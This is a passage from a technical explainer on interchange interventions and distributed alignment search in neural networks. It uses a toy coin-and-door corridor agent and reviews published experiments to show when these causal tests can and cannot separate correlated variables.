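| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
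| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

Ordinary DAS found a "country" subspace that usually changed the country but left the other attributes alone only 30% of the time. This is unsurprising, because every training label was for a change in the target attribute, so training didn't penalise a subspace that also carried the language and the continent. Multi-task DAS adds training examples in which the answer should stay the same, which raised the Iso score for country to 82.7 but lowered its Cause score by 18 points. The data already contained the information needed to separate the attributes better, but ordinary DAS didn't use it in its labels.

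Some attributes remained entangled even with the extra labels. Multi-task DAS could separate language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude, and all five supervised methods in the comparison had difficulty with the same pairs. Latitude and longitude were hard to separate even though the paper describes them as less correlated than country and continent or country and time zone. So the table of value pairs can show that a test is possible, but the network may still store the two variables in a way that the method can't separate.

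Mueller and colleagues later repeated the test for country, continent and language on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Half their prompts asked about the target attribute, so a swap that changed everything or nothing would score about 50%. At the best layer, DAS scored 85% and 83% for continent, 67% and 64% for country, and 70% on both models for language. These scores are averages over both kinds of prompt, so they show at most partial separation, and the least for country.

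### A corner that never moves

The third pattern comes from a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to walk through mazes to a piece of cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports that the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right during training. When the cheese was elsewhere in later mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

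In mazes of one size, the cheese can be in up to 25 positions during training, or fewer if some squares are walls, while the corner has only one position. The table of value pairs therefore has up to 25 rows and one column.

The first hypothesis is that some part of the state holds the corner's position. Swapping that variable replaces a value with itself, so the counterfactual label is always the move the network would make without the patch. If the hypothesis is right, the chosen part is also the same in both runs, so the difference h_s − h_b has no component along it, the patch changes nothing, and the IIA is 100%. But swapping any part of the state that the later layers ignore would also score 100%, and so would swapping nothing.

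Swapping the cheese's position can test more. Here are three rules the network might follow:

- Go to the cheese, wherever it is.
- Go to the corner, wherever the cheese is.
- Go to the cheese if it is in the 5 × 5 block, and otherwise go to the corner.

In an example base maze, the mouse has reached a fork. The upward path leads to the corner and to the cheese, and the right-hand path leads to a different square in the block. In the source maze, the cheese is on that square. After the cheese's position is swapped, the first and third rules predict that the mouse will turn right, while the second predicts that it will continue upwards. Training pairs can therefore provide evidence against the second rule. Ordinary behaviour can too, at any fork where the cheese and the corner lie in different directions. The swap adds evidence about where in the network the cheese's position is stored.

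The first and third rules give the same label for every such pair, because every source has its cheese inside the block. The difference between these two rules is the one that matters once the cheese can be anywhere. If the cheese had always been on the corner square, neither variable would have changed, and the swaps couldn't have tested the second rule either.

The restriction to mazes of one size matters. Suppose the training set also contained small mazes drawn in the middle of the same grid. The top-right block of a small maze would then lie outside the top-right block of a large one. If the network stores the cheese's position on the grid, a swap from a small maze into a large one would put the cheese outside the large maze's block, and the first and third rules would predict different moves. Both inputs would come from the training set. An experimenter can check the dataset for such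 pairs before using the network.

### Different values, same answers

The fourth pattern looks the most like a hopeless case, because no amount of ordinary behaviour can separate the variables. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how language models answer questions about lists of people and things. They considered three ways in which a model could find the answer:

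- The *positional* mechanism stores the place in the list that the question is about, and retrieves whatever is there.
- The *lexical* mechanism stores the name in the question, and retrieves the item that goes with that name.
- The *reflexive* mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself, and follows it to the place in the text where the answer appears.

On an ordinary prompt, all three give the right answer. This pair of prompts nevertheless separates them:

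| | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2nd | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3rd | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4th | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

In the source run, the positional variable is "second", the lexical variable is "Ann", and the reflexive variable is a pointer to "pie". The experimenters copy the source run's internal state into the base run just before the model retrieves its answer. The model then completes the retrieval using the base's list. The second item in that list is jam, Ann's item is ale, and the pointer leads to pie. If the patch has no effect, the answer remains tea. Each hypothesis therefore predicts a different word, although both prompts are ordinary and all three mechanisms answer both correctly.

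The source and base prompts need different lists. Within one list, each place goes with one name and one item, so the variables match one to one. If the source had used the base's list and asked about Joe, all three mechanisms would have predicted jam. The experimenters broke the match by rearranging the people and items between prompts.

They also didn't need to know where the model stored each variable, because they copied the whole *residual stream* vector (the running state that each layer reads and adds to) at the last word of the prompt. The source therefore supplied all three values together, and the answer showed which of them the later layers followed. The model had produced the copied vector itself, although the vector now appeared alongside a different list.

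#### What the models did

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and tested two of those models on all ten of their tasks. The ten tasks included objects in boxes, musicians at a festival and drinks in a restaurant. The main experiments used lists of 20 groups.

Earlier work, mostly on lists of two or three groups, had supported the positional mechanism. On the longer lists, this mechanism controlled the answer when the copied position was at the beginning or the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2 2B's answers. Many of the remaining answers were items near the copied position, which suggests that the model represented the position only roughly. The other two mechanisms partly compensated for this imprecision.

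How much the model relied on each mechanism depended on where the answer stood in its group. It relied more on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last, as in "What does Tim love?", and more on the reflexive one when the answer came first, as in "Who loves tea?" This is probably because these models can only pass information forwards through a text. "Tea" comes after "Tim", so the model can't store "tea" at the word "Tim" for later use as a lookup key, but it can store a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea".

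The experimenters then combined the mechanisms in one formula. For a list of n groups, the score for choosing the item in group i is

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1[i = i_L] + w_ref · 1[i = i_R].

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive variables point to after the swap. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, with a width σ that depends on i_P, and 1[...] equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref depend on i_L and i_R respectively. To fit the formula, the experimenters ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R in a list of 20.

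On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions for Gemma-2 2B on the music task scored 0.95 on average. A model that always chose the item at the copied position scored 0.44, slightly worse than the 0.50 scored by giving every item the same probability. Replacing the bell curve with a single sharp peak lowered the full formula's score to about 0.85. The swaps therefore showed that the network used all three variables rather than just one, and how their influence varied.

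The experimenters also tried prompts where two mechanisms pointed to the same item. The model consistently chose that item, so either hypothesis would have scored well. They could tell how much each mechanism contributed only from pairs where the two pointed to different items.

#### The pointer and the answer

The design did not separate one pair of hypotheses. The reflexive mechanism predicts "pie", which is also the answer to the source prompt. If the patched model outputs "pie", the copied state may have contained either a pointer to "pie" or the answer itself.

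Gur-Arieh and colleagues resolved this with a second dataset, in which the source's answer doesn't appear in the base. Suppose that answer is "cod". If the patch carried the finished answer, the model would output "cod", whereas a pointer to cod would have nothing to point to in the base's list. When they patched at the same layer as before, the model did not output "cod", which favours the pointer.

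When they patched one layer later, after the model had retrieved its answer, it did output "cod". So the model doesn't generally suppress answers that aren't in the prompt, which could otherwise have explained the earlier failure. They also stopped the last word from attending to the item that the pointer referred to. The model again failed to output that item unless it had already retrieved it.

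This confound is easy to miss when each hypothesis appears to make its own prediction. The experimenters had listed three mechanisms that each predicted a different word, but a fourth possibility, copying the answer, predicted the same word as one of them. A dataset can therefore separate all the listed hypotheses and still fail to separate one of them from a hypothesis that was left out.

They also designed pairs that change one variable at a time. In one pair, the base has a pen in box A, then a ball in box Q, and the question is where the ball is. The source has the same objects in the same boxes, but the ball comes first. They copied the state at each box name in the source to the same box name in the base. Box A now carries the label "second", so a model that looks for the second item should answer A, while a model that looks for the ball should still answer Q. Another source keeps the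 order of the boxes but swaps their contents, which reverses the two predictions. With such pairs, they found positional and lexical information at the box names in layers 12 to 19 of Gemma-2 2B, and reflexive information in layers 6 to 12.

#### Studies that reused the design

Several papers from 2026 build on these experiments. One of them, *Bucketing the Good Apples*, presents a way to diagnose where a causal explanation holds and where it fails. It repeated the positional test on Gemma-2 2B with the restaurant task and found the same U-shaped curve, with good predictions at the ends of the list and poor ones in the middle.

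In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) used the swaps to explain a difference in generalisation. They trained a small transformer to answer questions about lists of up to eight coloured shapes. It reached perfect accuracy on these lists but averaged 37.2% on longer ones. They then trained it further on pictures of the shapes, followed by a mixture of pictures and text, still with no more than eight objects. Accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%.

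Interchange interventions on lists of up to eight objects showed that the text-only model relied almost entirely on position, while the model trained on images mostly matched the content of the question (the lexical mechanism, which this paper calls symbolic). Swaps between inputs of the training length therefore revealed an internal difference between the models that was connected with their behaviour on longer inputs. The connection isn't exact, since adding filler tokens to the text-only training raised accuracy on longer lists to 57.5% even though the model remained mostly positional.

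Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, applied the three-way test to 22 language models and 29 tasks. They compared uniform models, which encode word positions the same way at every layer, with hybrids, which vary the encoding between layers. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers combined was at least 0.59 for every uniform model and at most 0.53 for every hybrid. Of the answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, 65% were positional in Qwen2.5 72B and 22% in Gemma-4 2B.

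These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models with the same size and training settings. The first encodes positions at every layer, and each layer has access to the whole text. Its ratio was 0.30. The second limits half the layers to a short stretch of text, which raised the ratio to 0.40. The third also removes explicit position information from the other layers, which cut the ratio to 0.14. Removing that information also raised accuracy from 44.0% to 80.8% when the model had to return several values from a long text, but lowered it from 75.4% to 57.4% when the model had to pick one key from four that had two of their four words in common. The reflexive prediction is again the source's own answer, so the three-way counts depend on choosing a layer before the model has retrieved that answer.

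*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tests two hypotheses with one set of prompts. The base prompt lists an apple and then jade, and later someone puts a map and then a photo into boxes. In the source prompt, the box that the question asks about contains an orange, which was the second object listed, and a pear, which was the first object moved. If the swapped part of the state holds positions, the patched model should answer with the base's objects in those positions, jade (listed second) and map (moved first). To test whether it holds the identity of the words instead, the experimenters kept the same prompt pairs and changed the expected answers to orange and pear.

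### When a pair separates two variables

The condition behind all these cases is simple to state. Let F_A(v, b) be the output of the first high-level model when its variable has the value v and everything else comes from the base b. Let F_B(w, b) be the same for the second model. The two agree on ordinary behaviour if, for every available input x,

F_A(A(x), x) = F_B(B(x), x).

A swap from source s into base b separates them if

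F_A(A(s), b) ≠ F_B(B(s), b).

With n inputs, the first equation covers only the n cases where base and source are the same input. It does not directly constrain the n² − n ordered pairs of different inputs. The prompts about Ann and Tim satisfy both conditions, because "second place" and "Ann" lead to the same food in the source's list and to different foods in the base's.

For the two labels to differ, at least one of the variables must change between base and source, since otherwise both labels are the base's usual output. But a change isn't sufficient, because in the corridor the coin and the door both change sides and the labels change together.

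In multiple-choice questions, a small change to the data can separate two variables that otherwise always agree. If the options always have the letters A to D in that order, the position of the right answer and its letter match one to one. Mueller and colleagues therefore included sources with random letters. Suppose the right answer is fourth in the base, with the letter D, and second in the source, with the letter M. Swapping in the source's position should give B, the letter of the base's second option, while swapping in the source's letter should give M. On Gemma-2 2B, DAS reached 93% for the position and 97% for the letter at the best layers.

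The result can also depend on which prompt is the source. In an experiment that used digits as option labels, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports that a source with digits moved a base with the original labels to the source's position in 92.4 to 95.8% of pairs. When the digits were in the base instead, the figure was only 45.3 to 49.3%, although the model answered 95.0% of the digit questions correctly without a patch. An experimenter who tested only one direction would have reached a conclusion about how well the position variable explains the model that depended on which direction they chose.

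Interchange interventions can separate two variables that give the same output on every unaltered input if their labels differ for at least one ordered pair of available inputs.

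## What distributed alignment search returns on training inputs

Every pair of training episodes in the corridor gives the coin and the door the same label. DAS still runs on these pairs and can return a direction with an IIA of 100%. The toy agent is small enough that we can work out which directions score this well. They cover half of all possible angles, and the one DAS selects isn't the coordinate the agent uses.

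### Every angle in the toy network

The coin-follower has internal state (a, b) and readout z = a. With k = 1, DAS searches for a single direction (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the angle from the a-axis. At 0° the swap copies only the coin's coordinate, and at 90° it copies only the door's. Adding 180° to θ gives the same line, so θ only needs to cover half a turn.

The base has everything on the left, (−1, −1), and the source has everything on the right, (+1, +1). Their difference is (2, 2), which measures 2 cos θ + 2 sin θ along the chosen direction. The patch adds this amount of the direction to the base, so the first coordinate, and with it the readout, becomes

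z = −1 + 2 cos²θ + 2 sin θ cos θ = cos 2θ + sin 2θ.

The counterfactual label is "right", so the direction passes if z is positive, which holds for every θ between −22.5° and 67.5°. Swapping from right to left reverses all the signs and gives the same range. Swaps between identical episodes change nothing, so they always pass. Over the four ordered pairs, IIA is therefore 100% inside the range and 50% outside it.

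For the door-follower, the readout is the second coordinate, sin 2θ − cos 2θ. It is positive between 22.5° and 112.5°.

| θ | Patched state | Coin-follower walks | Door-follower walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, −1) | right | left |
| 22.5° | (1.41, 0) | right | undecided |
| 45° | (1, 1) | right | right |
| 60° | (0.37, 1.37) | right | right |
| 90° | (−1, 1) | left | right |
| 120° | (−1.37, −0.37) | left | left |

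A random direction has a 50% chance of passing for either agent. The direction at 60° scores 100% for the coin-follower even though it is 60° from the coin's axis and only 30° from the door's. Every direction between 22.5° and 67.5° passes for both agents, so a perfect score for one of these directions doesn't show which coordinate the agent reads.

For any agent whose readout w₁a + w₂b works perfectly in training, the passing range is 90° wide and centred halfway between the direction (w₁, w₂) and 45°. With weights (0.7, 0.3), it runs from about −11° to 79°. The 45° direction passes for all these agents. It also passes for the AND agent, whose readout is a + b − 1, but neither coordinate passes by itself because that agent's range is 15° to 75°.

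### Which passing direction DAS prefers

IIA depends only on which way the agent walks. The training loss for DAS is usually cross-entropy, which also keeps falling as the network assigns more probability to the counterfactual label. If z is the log odds of walking right and the counterfactual label is "right", the loss is lowest where z is highest.

For the coin-follower, the best direction is 22.5°, where z is 1.41, compared with 1 at 0°. A search that started on the coin's coordinate, at 0°, would therefore move towards the door's. For the door-follower, the best direction is 67.5°.

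This is an instance of a general result that Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved and checked in the proof language Lean. Let Δ be the change in the internal state from base to source, and let w be the direction in state space that raises the output fastest, with a length equal to the rate. To first order, meaning that the output responds to the state approximately linearly, swapping along a unit direction d changes the output by

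(d·Δ)(w·d).

The first factor is how far the swap moves the state along d, and the second is how strongly the output responds to that movement. The first is largest when d points along Δ, and the second when d points along w. Their product is largest when d is halfway between Δ and w. In the corridor, Δ points at 45° and the coin-follower's w at 0°, so the product is largest when d points at 22.5°.

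Copying the whole state changes the output by w·Δ. If α is the angle between w and Δ, and is less than 90°, the best single direction has

½(1 + 1/cos α)

times the effect of the whole state. This ratio exceeds 1 unless the two directions coincide. At 45° it is 1.207. Copying the whole state raises the coin-follower's z by 2, from −1 to +1, while a swap along 22.5° raises it by 2.41.

Swapping part of a state can have a larger effect than swapping all of it, because the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole, and one of them can be negative. Here, a swap along 112.5°, the direction perpendicular to 22.5°, lowers z by 0.41, and DAS gets a larger effect by leaving that part of the change out. The larger effect doesn't make 22.5° a purer representation of the coin's side, since the coin's own coordinate, at 0°, has exactly the effect of the whole state, and so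 does the 45° direction, which weights the coin and the door equally.

### How large the excess is in language models

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the prediction on 90 language tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Each task had pairs of prompts, a base and a source, with different expected next words. They measured the log odds of the source's word over the base's. Their reference value was the *total effect*, the change in these log odds when the source prompt replaces the base prompt. Copying the entire last internal state before the output from the source run into the base run has exactly this effect, because nothing else from the base run can influence the answer.

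DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total, depending on the model. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the change in the state and the direction the output reads was 79.7°, much wider than in the corridor. At that angle, the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the total effect. The angle, measured before any training, predicted the largest effect of a single direction with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6%, depending on the model. That range excludes Gemma-2-9B, which fits the linear approximation less well because it caps its output scores.

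One of their examples is a short film review that Qwen2.5-0.5B has to complete with "great" or "terrible". Patching the learned direction at the last internal state moved the log odds by 2.98 times the total effect. When they patched the tenth layer at the word "cherished", copying the whole state had 0.10 times the total effect and patching the learned direction had 0.86 times. Almost all of this difference depended on changes in *attention*, the mechanism that passes information between words. When they held the attention weights at their values from the base run, the learned direction's effect fell to 0.09 times the total effect.

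In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state copying at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of a layer and a part of the sentence. At 4,300 combinations, DAS changed the output although copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, even when combined with copying at one other part of the sentence. Most of those DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times the total. But a researcher who checked only whether the learned swap worked could conclude that the network uses the variable at a place that passes almost nothing on.

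Held-out prompts don't always reveal the problem. They remove effects that depend on the particular names or places in the training prompts, but a direction can exceed the total effect on new names too. IIA can also fail to reveal it, since DAS and whole-state copying both had perfect accuracy in 317 of the 1,103 cases where DAS exceeded the total effect. The same is true in the corridor, where 0°, 22.5° and the whole state all score 100%.

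Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested whether a second, correlated variable could explain the excess. In six tasks from a benchmark called CausalGym, the model must choose a verb that agrees with a singular or plural noun. The original pairs change the noun along with its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". The change of noun might push the output one way while the change in number pushed it the other, so they built pairs that changed only the number. The excess remained in all 84 combinations of task and model, and changing only the noun had no effect on average.

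The new pairs separate number from the identity of the noun, but as Tanyel and Ayvaz note, they can't separate number from some other feature of the plural form, because the two still change together. This is the same problem as in the corridor example, but in a real dataset, and measuring the size of the effect more carefully doesn't solve it.

### Changing the objective

If the excess arises because cross-entropy rewards larger effects, a different loss could remedy it. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced cross-entropy with the squared difference between the effect of the swap and the total effect for that pair of prompts. With the same random starting directions as before, the learned direction's effect at the last internal state differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0%.

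The search's target matters inside the network, where one location may carry only part of the total effect. When the search aimed at the total effect, its results still exceeded the effect of copying the whole state at that location, by a median of 0.09 times the total effect. Most results came close to the whole-state effect when the search aimed at that instead.

In the corridor, the new target is an increase of 2 in z, from −1 to +1. For the coin-follower, two directions achieve this, because cos 2θ + sin 2θ = 1 at both 0° and 45°. The new target rules out 22.5° and 60°, but it still allows both the coordinate that the agent uses (0°) and an equal mixture of coin and door (45°). The starting direction determines which of the two gradient descent reaches. Any start between −67.5° and 22.5° leads to 0°, and any start between 22.5° and 112.5° leads to 45°. Each range covers half the possible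 starting directions.

For the door-follower, the two solutions are 45° and 90°. So if the search returns 45°, the IIA and the effect are the same for both agents.

If it returns 0°, the experimenter has found the right coordinate but still has no evidence about which variable that coordinate represents. The coin model and the door model give the same labels on training inputs, so they set the same target under either loss. The new objective better measures how much the network does at a location, as Tanyel and Ayvaz intended, but it doesn't identify the variable.

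### The dispute over unused directions

The 60° direction passes for the coin-follower only because the patch carries information from the door's coordinate, which this agent ignores, into the coin's coordinate, which it reads. The direction has a component of 0.5 on the coin's coordinate and 0.87 on the door's. The two runs differ by 2.73 along it, and 1.73 of that comes from the door's coordinate. The patch adds half of the 2.73 to the coin's coordinate, raising z from −1 to 0.37. Without the door's contribution, z would rise only to −0.5 and the agent would still walk left.

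Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that this can mislead researchers about where a network does its work. They described an extreme form that combines two kinds of direction:

- A *disconnected* direction varies with the input, but no change along it affects the output.
- A *dormant* direction hardly varies between the inputs, but would affect the output if something changed it.

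Swapping either the disconnected part or the dormant part alone has no effect on the output. When they are combined into one direction, the disconnected part differs between the two runs and the dormant part carries that difference to the output.

Their example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first value is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries the number. With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, swapping the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping along the direction that weights the first two values equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Both swaps produce the source's output, although the second doesn't change the value that normally carries the number.

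#### The experiments with GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a trained model, GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that the model represents whether this name came first or second and uses that to predict the answer. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search for a single direction encoding this binary variable, in two places in the eighth layer.

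One place was the residual stream, and the other was the inside of an *MLP*, a small network within the layer that reads from the residual stream and adds its result back. According to the earlier work, this MLP contributed little to the task. Its hidden state has 3,072 dimensions and its output has only 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected.

They measured how much each swap reduced the model's lead for the right name over the wrong one, in log odds. A reduction of 100% means the lead disappeared on average. They also counted how often the model switched to the other name.

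| Part of the state swapped | Reduction in the lead | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden state of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that three key attention heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

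The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, and swapping the entire hidden state slightly increased the lead. The residual-stream direction kept much more of its effect, and it closely matched the direction that most affected the attention heads that copy the name. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the direction DAS found in the residual stream was faithful and the one it found in the MLP was illusory. They also found a stronger direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions don't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

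They found a similar pattern when they swapped facts in GPT-2 XL, for instance to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They advised running DAS on the residual stream, where a layer's information can't bypass the swap, and checking the result by means other than its effect on the output.

#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They objected first to the definition of an illusion. In the copying network, the third hidden value is supposed to be the faithful one. But a direction that points along it also has a disconnected part, because raising the third value by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When Wu and colleagues removed that part, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the supposedly faithful direction counts as an illusion under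 that definition.

This calculation leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as a swap along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues wrote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. The illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction in the network remains once the disconnected parts are removed. The test therefore can't identify the illusory direction in the example meant to explain it, with or without rescaling. In GPT-2's MLP, many directions remain, so the test can be more informative there.

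No input produces (3, 2, 1) or (1, 0, 5), so creating an unnatural state is not enough to set the illusory swap apart. Makelov and colleagues acknowledged that the distinction in their toy example was artificial, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates gives the illusory direction the role of the faithful one. For the real model, they argued that the boundaries between attention heads and MLPs are meaningful, and that mixing them would produce a less natural explanation.

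Wu and colleagues also objected to the evidence from GPT-2. The model solved the task 91.6% of the time, so they considered an IIA of 4.2% a failure to find the variable. A swap can greatly reduce the lead without changing the answer. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the lead by about half. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point. Several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a part that consistently removes half the lead can matter even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

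Both points seem reasonable. A researcher who required a high IIA would not have accepted the MLP direction, but the copying network and the corridor show that a high IIA isn't a sufficient safeguard.

The third objection, to the experiment with facts, also applies to the corridor. Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues pointed out that such a direction fits a dummy model that always returns the source's answer. In the corridor without a lamp, the coin model and the door model both predict the source's answer after every swap, so a score of 100% supports the dummy model just as well. Adding the lamp rules out the dummy model, because some labels then match neither the base's answer nor the source's, but it doesn't distinguish the coin model from the door model.

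#### What the dispute means for correlated variables

Makelov and colleagues showed that a successful swap can depend on information that the network doesn't normally use. This can easily happen with correlated variables, because a network that follows the coin may well encode the door's side for some other purpose. Nothing in DAS prevents it from including the door's coordinate if that raises the score.

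Wu and colleagues established that a direction with an unused component isn't necessarily wrong. The internal states produced by inputs usually vary in ways that later layers ignore, and a representation can include that variation.

Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison with the whole state is informative about such cases but doesn't settle them. The illusory direction in the copying network has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it has no excess effect to detect. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues judged faithful has a larger effect than the whole state, 140.7% compared with 123.6%.

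Settling this dispute would not tell the researchers the agent's goal in the corridor. Suppose they inspect the readout, remove the part of the 60° direction that doesn't affect it, and are left with coordinate a. They would then know what the agent reads, but training episodes still wouldn't show whether a follows the coin or the door.

### How much freedom the search has

The search described so far only rotates the state. A more flexible search can make the problem worse, because it can fit hypotheses unrelated to how the network works.

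#### The hierarchical equality experiment

The experiment with two pairs of objects tests this well because the competing hypotheses give different labels. Geiger and colleagues used a network with three hidden layers and represented each object as a random vector. The trained network made no errors, even on vectors it had never seen. For each high-level model, they generated 640,000 training examples for DAS, drawing the sources so that the variable of interest could change.

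Besides the model with both equality relations and the one with the first object's identity, they tried a third model, which stores only whether the left pair is equal. These are the best results for the network with 16 neurons per layer and the largest subspaces they tried:

| High-level variable | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left equality relation | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
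| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Distributed alignment search found support for the equality relations in the first layer but almost none in the third, and its accuracy for the first object stayed near chance across layers. It therefore did not fit every hypothesis it was given.

Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the task. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but IIA increased when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A large random network contains many accidental mechanisms, and DAS can search through them for one that produces the desired labels. Geiger and colleagues took the small-network results as evidence that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour, but the large-network results are a reason to run the same control before interpreting a high IIA.

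#### When any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the search can use any reversible transformation of the state instead of just a rotation. They proved that every algorithm for a task then has a perfect alignment with every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
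2. Different inputs always produce different internal states, in every layer.
3. In every layer, there is some state that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to place the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

Intuitively, if every input has its own internal state, that state identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated transformation can then look up what the algorithm would do with that input and make the swap produce the required output, regardless of how the network itself solves the task. Sutter and colleagues describe this construction as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't show that a search could learn such a transformation from limited data.

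Their experiments suggest that it often can. They repeated the equality experiment with a reversible neural network in place of the rotation. The score for the equality relations again fell in the deeper layers with rotations, but with the reversible network it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the scores no longer indicated where the variable was located. The score for the first object's identity stayed around 50%, which they attributed to the reversible network's limited capacity. When they applied the reversible network to a model with random weights, the score for the equality relations was still over 80%.

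The same result held for the task of choosing between two names, in language models from the Pythia family. Models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but the flexible search could still align the task's algorithm with them. The search also reached a perfect score on randomly initialised models of every size tested. In the model with 410 million parameters, the score was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to solve the task at around step 3,000. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

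The overfitting did show when the training and test sentences used different names, because the learned transformation then failed on the test sentences. That is a good reason to test on new names, but testing on new episodes wouldn't help in the corridor if they also have the coin and the door together. A direction can generalise perfectly to those episodes whether it is labelled "coin" or "door".

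#### Why linear maps don't break the tie

The theorem does not apply when DAS is restricted to rotations, and in these experiments that restriction made the scores much more informative. In the Pythia model, the score with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy during training. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take this as support for linear representations, but said they could not justify the intuition formally. They also noted that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy, so linear maps, too, may partly learn the task.

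Restricting the map can expose a bad hypothesis if that hypothesis needs a complicated map to fit its labels and a better hypothesis doesn't. But "coin" and "door" have the same labels on training inputs, so they score the same under any map, even one limited to single neurons or one fixed coordinate. Penalizing complexity doesn't separate them either, because both hypotheses can use the same map.

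The search in the toy network is already about as simple as possible, with one angle to choose and a linear readout. Even so, a 90° range of angles scores perfectly, and the coin and door hypotheses tie at every angle. Limiting the map becomes useful once the two hypotheses predict different labels for some sources. A single direction then has to produce the right answer for those sources as well as the ordinary ones, whereas a flexible map could fit many of the new cases as exceptions.

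## Testing with inputs on which the variables differ

The most direct way to separate two correlated variables is to build inputs on which they differ, which training left out. In the corridor, these are episodes with the coin at one end and the door at the other. The experimenter uses them in swaps alongside ordinary episodes. The agent stays frozen, because training on the new episodes could change which object it follows.

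### Building and pairing the inputs

The test set should include some inputs for every empty cell in the table of value pairs. These inputs should otherwise resemble the training inputs, with the usual lamps, corridor lengths and starting positions. If they don't, the agent may be responding to an unusual corridor rather than to the separated objects.

The next step is to run the network on the new inputs without patching. Mueller and colleagues say that a model should generally do well on both the original and source inputs before anyone analyses it. On a distinguishing input, doing well means reaching either of the two objects. Accuracy is the wrong measure here because an agent that has learned to go to the door is competent when it walks there. If the agent gets stuck between the objects, a swap that uses the episode is hard to interpret.

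Language models sometimes answer a new input wrongly, and a label based on the correct answer then describes the task rather than the model. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* measured the effect of this on school science questions. In 111 test pairs, Gemma-2 2B had answered the source question wrongly. A subspace trained on the model's own answer probabilities carried that wrong answer into the base in 85.9% of these pairs, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers.

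The pairs should include swaps in which only the coin changes sides, swaps in which only the door does, and swaps in which both do. The experimenter can pair episodes at random instead of matching them by hand. If all four kinds of episode are equally common, a quarter of the swaps will change only the coin and another quarter only the door. The shuffling experiment in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* showed that random pairing does little harm.

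Finally, the experimenter should keep some inputs out of the search and test the learned direction on them. For one task, Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set with names and objects that don't appear in the public data. For correlated variables, holding out a whole combination of values also helps, as the toy network shows.

### The toy network with all four states

The coin-follower has internal state (a, b) and readout z = a. Write LR for an episode with the coin on the left and the door on the right, and similarly for the other three. Swapping along the direction at angle θ gives

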